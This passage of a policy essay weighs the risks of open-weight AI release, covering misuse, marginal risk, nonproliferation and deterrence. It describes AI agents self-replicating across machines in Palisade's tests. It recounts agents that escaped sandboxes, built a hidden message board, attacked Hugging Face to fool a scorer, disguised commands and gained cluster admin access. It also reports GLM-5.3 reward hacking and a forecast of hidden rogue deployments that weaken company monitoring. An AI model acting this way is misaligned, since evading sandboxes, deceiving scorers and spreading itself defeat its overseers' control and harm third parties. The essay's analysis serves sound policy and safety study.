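Seger and colleagues draw on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe about when publication helps defenders. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps them, because attackers would probably have found it anyway and an automatic update can fix it completely. With AI, fixes tend to be slower and less complete, and only changes in wider society can reduce some kinds of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing more capable AI would favor attackers. The balance probably differs between computer security, where a fix can take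 hours, and biology, where a fix may require a new vaccine.

These criticisms make the table's numbers useless as forecasts. But the basic worry remains, because wide release still adds some capable attackers and the developer cannot exclude them.

Bostrom estimated that halving the number of would-be attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce this kind of risk by perhaps only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future disaster would take. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere across five orders of magnitude, halving the group covers only about 6% of that range. By this reasoning, license terms and deleted download pages do little, and a serious policy would have to cut access by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

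### Nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they restrict the materials for weapons of mass destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their model weights from theft, and hosted models would have safeguards against misuse.

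Publishing a model's weights would undo most of this, because anyone could then download them without having to steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rule out open-weight release of models with the skills of an expert virologist. They would still spread technologies that help defenders more than attackers. They also accept that nonproliferation only delays the danger, and that governments would have to use that time to prepare.

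The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for AI chips than for model weights. Uranium is heavy, scarce and detectable, and a state that gives some away has less left. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so controls can limit who has the weights before publication but can do almost nothing afterward.

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose any country racing to monopolize advanced AI, and expect rival states to deter one another from seizing a monopoly. This answers part of the argument for open weights, because several governments with strong models could still check each other. But it offers their citizens much less. A world in which a few great powers deter each other and nobody else has strong models is close to the one Orwell feared in 1945.

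### Marginal risk

Supporters of release reply that these arguments often ignore the tools attackers already have, including search engines, textbooks, hosted models and earlier open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that a release should be judged only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing tools. If ten independent attackers each have a 2% chance of success with existing tools and a 2.1% chance with the new model, the release raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 18.3% to 19.1%, and the case against it has to rest on that increase of 0.8 percentage points.

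*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing misuse risk. An analyst specifies who might attack and how, then assesses the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst next gives evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that release would add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had often covered different steps and made different assumptions, which explained some of their disagreements. They judged the marginal risk low in some cases, but found too little research to assess it for misuses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

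Measuring marginal risk was a useful correction to studies that showed a model giving dangerous advice without checking whether a library would give the same advice. But a lack of evidence about marginal risk is not evidence that the risk is low, and a company that wants to publish a model can easily confuse the two. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was high-level consensus by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right measure.

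OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show how the measure works. Zhang recounts that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But DeepSeek and Moonshot had already released open-weight models that scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b, so the added risk from its release looked small on this test.

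Bengio and colleagues reply that a series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each addition looks acceptable, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose there are 100 capable attackers, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and every release raises that chance by 10% of its current value. The risk of disaster starts at 9.5% and reaches about 49% after twenty releases. No single release adds much more than three percentage points, so each developer could have passed a test that allowed up to four.

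Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. A developer deciding today cannot recall anyone else's model, so it can reasonably ask what its own release would add. A government making rules for all developers should ask where the whole series of releases is heading, and measure each one against a baseline from a fixed date. But when developers work in several countries, usually no one is in a position to answer the second question. Zhang and Bengio et al. both note that baselines are also hard to establish.

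If supporters of release count only the risk that an open-weight model adds to what is already available, they should in fairness count only the benefit it adds. When a rival has already published an equally good model, another one adds little danger, but it also does little more to restrain a powerful company.

### When the remedy is concentrated control

Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world are drastic. To show what intensive policing might look like, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to the cloud. AI examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. States would also need to accept strong global governance. He writes that a single superpower able to impose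 rules on everyone else in an emergency would be enough to deal with this danger.

This would be concentrated control, or very close to it. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and that a captured world government might never let anyone try an alternative. He calls a system kept ready for use "turnkey totalitarianism", though he thinks requiring several independent bodies to consent to its use might limit abuse. He does not decide whether the protection is worth the danger. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

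Keeping some models' weights private is a far milder measure than making everyone wear a camera. The provider of a hosted model monitors what people ask the model and can leave the rest of their lives private. But one company withholding its weights does not keep a capability scarce. To do that, governments would have to monitor chips, data centers and developers around the world, and they would have more to monitor every year as training costs fall. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 by September 2022. A rule that at first covered a few large companies could eventually require inspecting universities and small businesses.

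Wide release could also lead to surveillance through the public's reaction to a catastrophic attack. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. After an attack that killed millions, governments would probably extend controls beyond AI companies. People who value open weights as a protection against tyranny therefore have their own reason to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of them, since the first such attack might end the freedom to publish models at all.

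## The case that wide release leads to AI systems no one controls

Some opponents of wide release worry more about people losing control of AI without anyone having planned it than about deliberate misuse. They make two separate claims. One is that downloaded models will lead to rogue deployments, meaning AI systems that run without the authority or effective oversight of any responsible person. The other is that competition among the many holders of these models will push people out of important decisions, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other, because a single disobedient copy is enough for a rogue deployment, while the competition claim doesn't depend on disobedience.

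### What a rogue deployment would need

A person could start a rogue deployment by giving an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to act over many steps) a goal and some rented machines, then walking away. An agent could also start one by copying its model to a place its operators don't check. Either way, the agent would have to keep itself running. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of 201 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, divides this ability into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, running them on new computers, acquiring resources such as money, and persisting.

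An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download its own weights, while one that runs on a closed model would have to steal them from a company that guards them.

The best evidence on copying comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American AI safety group Palisade Research. The researchers told agents to break into a vulnerable test machine and install a working copy of an open-weight model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. It runs on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In another test it copied itself from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction. Closed models quickly got better at installing a working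 copy of an open-weight model. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, did so in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%.

The test machines were easy targets, each with no real defenses and one simple flaw that the agents knew where to find. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, and expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. The target also needs powerful chips, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

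Even unreliable copying could let an agent spread, because the number of copies grows if each one makes more than one working copy, on average, before someone removes it. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would allow roughly 240 to 480 attempts. An agent would therefore spread if it succeeded once in 200 attempts, but die out if it succeeded only once in 500. These figures are very rough. The owner of an expensive chip would probably notice fairly soon that a stranger was using it, and the supply of suitable machines would run out. But the figures suggest that faster detection could matter as much as stronger defenses against intrusion.

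There is less evidence on whether agents could pay for their own hardware. Palisade supplied the machines, so its agents had nothing to pay for. At the prices above, renting one chip would cost about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. An agent might earn that through freelance programming or fraud, or a human backer might pay it. The most capable open-weight models need far more hardware. Companies that rent out large groups of chips can ask customers to identify themselves, and cutting off a suspicious customer is probably easier than stopping online fraud.

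Air and colleagues warn that once an agent starts spreading there is "no single off switch", because someone has to disable every copy. Many copies could do more than a few, but they also use a lot of electricity and network capacity, which makes them easier to find. A small rogue deployment might survive for years without being able to do much.

An agent that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025, although models' scores on the relevant skills rose from 5% to 60% in two years. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat self-replication as a capability that triggers stricter safeguards on its own. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a fairly mundane reason why agents might still start rogue deployments: developers train models to solve problems by any available means, and extra computing power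 helps with many problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

Someone can tell an open-weight model to spread. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using self-replicating agents than about AI getting out of control on its own.

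### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case so far of AI agents acting outside anyone's authority involved closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages through a shared software service, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

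The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks and had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had done it. METR found that over 90% of the agents already active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in, although agents recognized that this was outside their assignment and some refused.

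Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents off on July 13. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

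OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already begun stopping the test runs on the day of its alert, and that it quarantined the weights of the main model involved. OpenAI could quarantine them because the model ran on its own computers. If the agents had been running on a downloaded model, Hugging Face could still have removed them from its systems, but nobody could have quarantined every copy of the model.

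Closed models have the advantage that their developer can shut them off, but this only helps once someone notices a problem. An OpenAI team had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May. Engineers wiped that board in early July while repairing the service, without understanding what it was, and agents had built a new one by July 8. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company realized they had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company hadn't applied it to these tests.

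OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring about ordinary use of a hosted model, but less so about open-weight models, because each holder decides whether to add similar instructions or software. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

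METR's account is limited because it covers only about a week, OpenAI could remove confidential material, and the investigators relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In at least 7% of those transcripts, an agent disguised a command it was running. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

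Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she predicted that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. These agents could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit its later, stronger models, and might eventually control the company's AI development. This is a personal forecast, and the agents in July made little effort to hide from people. But if she is right, the most dangerous rogue deployment might start with a closed model, inside a company with far more chips than a hobbyist could rent, and the company might no longer be able to shut it down.

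### Obedience in open-weight models

The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. That October, the security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

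Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 followed instructions. In one set of tests, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in publicly available code. It could recognize some of the flaws because it had memorized the original code, so the researchers told it not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular called this reward hacking, which means earning a good score while breaking the rules of the task.

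Using memorized code in a test is very different from escaping human control. A model may also be bad at distinguishing what it remembers from what it has worked out, so some of the violations could be due to incompetence. AsiaOne mentions at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, but there was no evidence that any had escaped its operator's control.

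The result is still worrying because every operator of GLM-5.3 has to find out for itself how well the model follows rules. Irregular advises organizations to test this before giving the model more access or autonomy, which a careful bank will probably do but a start-up in a hurry may not.

### Competition among obedient systems

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that people could lose control even if every AI system reliably did what its owner wanted, and he told a story to show how.

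Researchers publish a new method for software that can plan and use language. Rival companies turn it into assistants that advise managers, and managers soon find that the assistants can direct staff themselves. Companies automate one level after another, sometimes including the chief executive. Those that keep people in charge make decisions more slowly and lose business, so they automate too. Automated companies in construction, utilities and manufacturing trade increasingly with one another, until together they can produce everything they need without anyone else. Governments struggle to regulate companies that move so fast and seem to be making everyone richer. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing aims incompatible with human survival, the companies are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them too heavily for basic needs. The companies gradually use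 up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch calls this kind of development a "robust agent-agnostic process". Replacing any one company or AI system would make little difference, because the replacement would face the same pressure.

In the discussion below the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story seems to need disobedient systems after all. If each system really served its owner, he argued, it would warn the owner where things were heading and help negotiate a way out. This is a good objection to the ending, in which even the owners die, but it works less well against the middle of the story. Each owner may understand the danger perfectly and still refuse to slow down first, much as fishing crews can empty a sea they all depend on.

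Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of laws, votes and consumer choice, but also because these systems have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. Because they are needed, people can influence these systems by refusing to cooperate.

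In their account, AI removes this leverage step by step. It becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more jobs, so wages make up a smaller share of income. The state gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from taxing wages, and it can run its offices and police with fewer people. It then has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments that live on oil revenue. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, and provide more of their companionship. These changes reinforce one another, because wealthy AI companies can influence laws and opinion while citizens lose the political influence they might use to resist. The loss may be permanent, and it can happen without any AI system seizing power.

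The main question is whether people can keep their rights once their labor is no longer needed. Encouragingly, pensioners do little paid work and still have a lot of political power. But they live among workers who can still strike and who expect to grow old themselves.

### Which steps depend on open weights

Most of Critch's story could happen with three closed providers. They would sell assistants to every company that could pay, and a company that refused to buy would still lose business. Automated companies could trade with each other just as easily through hosted models. Open weights would lower the price and let companies automate even if every provider refused to serve them, so the process might go faster.

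Open-weight models matter more when governments try to intervene. If every automated company depends on three providers, only those three have to agree to slow down, and a government can order each of them to limit what its models do. The order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June 2026 shows that this is possible. If the same companies run downloaded models, a government has to inspect each company. But officials might never use their power over the three providers, because by then most of the economy would depend on the providers, and the providers would have a great deal of influence over the officials. The providers would also be competing with one another and with foreign companies.

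Gradual disempowerment depends even less on open weights. People lose their leverage because machines can do their work, whoever holds the weights. A few closed providers might make this worse by collecting most of the income that used to go to workers. Open weights would spread some of that income among the companies that use AI, though it could still end up with the owners of chips and land. An unemployed translator would find a downloaded model useful, but it may not bring back paid work, because former clients can use the same model.

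So anyone who finds these two accounts convincing has only a modest reason to oppose open weights. Keeping models closed would preserve a few places where governments could slow things down, but it wouldn't make governments want to, and someone who gained control of those places could override everyone else.

### Would many holders deter one another?

Supporters of wide release hope that many holders of strong AI would keep one another in check. Political scientists have argued about a similar hope for nuclear weapons since Kenneth Waltz published *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* in 1981. Waltz argued that even unwise leaders can avoid a nuclear war if they see that an attack could get their own cities destroyed. A weak state can deter a strong one with a small arsenal, as long as some of it would survive a first strike. He therefore expected a gradual spread of these weapons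 to make war less likely.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their 1995 book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that the organizations handling nuclear weapons have their own routines and interests, and make mistakes. He argued that deterrence works only if no state attacks a rival that is still building its arsenal, both sides build forces that can survive a first strike, and nobody launches a weapon by accident or without authority. He doubted that new nuclear states would reliably meet any of these conditions.

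Sagan had found that even the United States came close to failing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them before takeoff.

The argument remains unsettled. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought a war at Kargil the following year. Waltz pointed out that the war stayed small, while Sagan pointed out that it happened at all. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which supports Waltz's view, but luck could also explain it.

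Even if Waltz was right about states, his argument applies poorly to downloaded AI models, because retaliation requires knowing who attacked. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it didn't know which model had powered the attack, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. OpenAI made the connection four days later. A state in a similar position might retaliate against the wrong country, or choose not to retaliate.

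Open-weight models can also have far more holders than nuclear weapons do. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, few enough for governments to know each other's leaders and set up hotlines, while a thousand holders form almost half a million. Building a bomb takes a state years and a large industry, so rivals have time to notice and adjust, and even Waltz favored only a gradual spread. But someone can download a small model in an afternoon and run it for a couple of dollars an hour.

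Many of the new holders would also have little to lose. Deterrence works on governments because they have cities, armies and offices they want to keep. A cult that expects the end of the world may not care about losing what it has, and a rogue deployment has no territory to threaten. Its copies might try to avoid deletion, but nobody can credibly threaten to delete copies they can't find.

Sagan's concern about unauthorized use, however, applies strongly to AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an experienced company that had not authorized the attack and didn't know it was happening. If they had attacked another country's power grid, that country might reasonably have treated it as an act of war.

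Deterrence looks more plausible among a handful of governments with strong AI, which can usually identify one another and have a lot to lose, but those governments don't need published weights to deter each other. Deterrence also does almost nothing to limit uncontrolled competition. A company that replaces its managers with AI is not attacking anyone, so its rivals have nothing to retaliate against and copy it.

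### Using many systems to contain a rogue one

Supporters of wide release have a better reply to the fear of rogue deployments. They argue that in a world with many capable AI systems, the others could detect a rogue one, fix the flaws it exploits and help people shut it down. The rogue system would also have far fewer chips than the others. If only a few companies had strong AI, everyone else would have to wait for those companies to notice the problem.

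The attack on Hugging Face supports this. Hugging Face first detected the intrusion with the help of AI. Its own agents then reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, using an open-weight model because hosted models had blocked the work. Hugging Face cut off the attackers six days before their developer noticed anything. According to OpenAI, a few of the attacking agents tried to stop others from taking private data.

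Most did not, though, which weakens the reply. The agents were separate runs of only a few models, and they readily adopted one another's goals. A thousand watchers running on copies of one popular open-weight model would probably share its flaws, and whatever persuaded one copy to misbehave might persuade the rest. The watchers need to come from several developers who train their models differently. Open weights can help if many developers publish strong models, but not if almost everyone downloads the same one.

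A rogue deployment can also persist after it has been contained. The Conficker worm, a self-spreading program that first appeared in 2008, was still turning up on computers more than ten years later. Its creators released several new versions in the first few months, partly to get around countermeasures, but then they stopped, and the worm became tolerable as defenses improved. A rogue AI agent could replace its own model with a stronger one whenever a developer published the weights. Defenders could upgrade at the same time, but they would have to do so on every machine they protect, including old ones in hospitals and water plants that nobody has updated for years.

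## Positions in between: testing, delay and capability limits

Most people in this debate would let developers publish some models, or publish them later, but they disagree about what a developer should have to show first.

### Amodei's statement of July 27, 2026

In July 2026, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the open letter defending open weights. Critics including David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, responded on July 27 in a statement on Anthropic's website.

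Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, since users pay only for the computing power to run them. He also thought a ban would do nothing about the two dangers that worried him most.

His first fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not the models have open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

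His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to this risk, because the developer gives up control of the model. But a ban on use by American businesses would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning such attacks.

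Amodei asked for three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. China makes few such chips itself, and he thinks it cannot overtake the United States without them.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He doesn't think distillation can put China ahead, but it can bring China within a few months of the best American models.
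- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to undergo testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities.

Amodei would presumably let developers publish any model that passed these tests. But he didn't specify a pass mark, and the choice of test could decide which models pass. If the tests take safeguards into account, a closed model may pass while an equally capable open one fails, because examiners have to assume that someone will remove the open model's safeguards. A rule that covers both kinds of model could then effectively ban the strongest open ones.

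He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears they would help attackers more, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

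Anthropic mainly sells access to closed models, so cheap open ones compete with it directly. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but replied that "that has never been my goal". His reply carries some weight because he was arguing against the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. But the measures he supports would help Anthropic too. Chip controls hold back its Chinese rivals, action on distillation makes its models harder to copy, and a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. Forlini (2026) suggested in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI had its own reason to oppose a ban, since it may not want the government to get used to deciding which models companies can offer.

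### Release below a tested threshold

OpenAI had already applied a testing rule to one of its own open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Before then, developers had usually reported how often a new model refused dangerous requests, which is a poor guide to what happens once someone removes the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead attacked the model before its release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, which barely affected its abilities, and then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

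OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests, and about level with it on a set of outside biology tests. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to publish. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified model had not reached High.

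Even in 2025, this rule would have prevented OpenAI from publishing the weights of ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that the company was already treating as High in biology.

The test's main weakness is that it is run only once. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective training methods of the time, but people will still have the weights when better methods exist. They also found that after OpenAI filtered about half of certain biology material out of gpt-oss's training data, the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained without the filtering. Filtering would probably have to be much more thorough for a developer to rely on it to keep a model below a threshold.

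A more detailed version of the rule came from Beijing in November 2026, written by the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model, whose risk must be acceptable even after someone has deliberately removed its safeguards. The developer can release a yellow-zone model in stages, give vetted researchers access to it, or host it while deciding whether to release the weights. If a model is in the red zone, the developer suspends its release.

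The zone depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Because publishing the weights worsens the first two, Tse and colleagues want an open-weight model to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also base the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models. One that surpasses them should get the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks.

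They acknowledge that the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society and too dangerous in a fragile one. But an openly released model becomes available in every country at once, so a careful developer would have to plan for the least prepared. They also leave out the risk of losing control of AI because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This omission is questionable because nobody can switch off every copy of a downloaded model.

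A developer whose model exceeds the capability threshold might be able to remove the dangerous capabilities and publish the rest of the model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American open-weight developer Thinking Machines, describes research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence, and Amodei pointed to work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules. If this research succeeded, developers could publish much stronger models under the same threshold. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far withheld modules in this way only at small scale.

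### Release after a delay

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), doubts that any limit on a dangerous capability can hold permanently. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching an earlier model falls quickly. The estimates for GPT-3 that Seger and colleagues cited imply a tenfold fall in about two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years. Toner compares keeping its capabilities from terrorists to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land.

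She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could make massively harmful attacks easier. Her alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous skill first appearing in a closed model and models with that skill becoming available to anyone. During that time, governments and companies could strengthen the computer systems that run power and water, build the newest models into security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

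Toner would therefore let nearly every capability spread eventually. She supports the existing lag between the best closed models and open ones, and says that proposals to delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two are close to her own view. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives similar reasons for preparing society, and adds that limiting the spread of capabilities blocks good uses along with bad ones.

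Better forecasts can also lengthen the buffer. Suppose evaluators predict a dangerous skill four months before any model has it. Open-weight developers match the closed models three months after the skill appears, then hold back the weights for another six. Defenders would have 13 months in total. They could repair a lot of software in that time, but probably could not prepare for an engineered virus if Amodei is right that this takes years. In that case, a developer that releases on a fixed date would publish before the defense is ready, though waiting for the defense might mean never publishing.

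Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

Z.AI chose a much shorter delay, about two weeks, for GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, 2026, it said that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it would test the model and strengthen its safeguards before publishing the weights. It gave selected security partners access first, in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and released the weights last. In Reuters, Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly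 justified delaying weights on safety grounds.

Z.AI argued that volunteer programmers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, which closed developers were reserving for a limited number of organizations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

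Two weeks gives defenders very little time. By then, Z.AI's models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and people have to write, test and install a patch for each one. The company also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, while still withholding the main model's weights. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

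Z.AI had planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. However, the model refused no requests in Irregular's simulated attacks that October, so the added safeguards seem to have done little. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, shows about 410,000 downloads in one month. The delay gave Z.AI time to test its model but probably did much less to strengthen everyone else's defenses.

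### Defensive technology first

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, focuses more on what people build than on when they publish it. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing ones that don't give more power to a central authority. Buterin's examples include air filters, wastewater monitoring that detects new diseases early, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions.

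Buterin argues that free societies do best when defense is easy. When attacking is easier, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or someone offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently. He shares Bostrom's worry about dangerous technology but rejects central control as the remedy, because the people at the center may cause the disaster themselves. As an example, he mentions the possibility that research funded by several governments started the Covid pandemic.

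Under d/acc, developers could keep publishing weights, but they and their funders would put defensive tools first. This approach works well for air filters, which are no use to an attacker, but less well for AI models, whose defensive and offensive skills are hard to separate. For instance, Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and the model's score for exploiting them more than doubled.

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, long before these defenses are ready. He first suggested making people legally liable for harm their AI causes. Liability could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses in an attack, which would give them a reason to secure it.

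If that was not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Under one design, industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would authorize all the chips or none, so nobody could use them to shut down a single rival.

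### Where governments stood in late 2026

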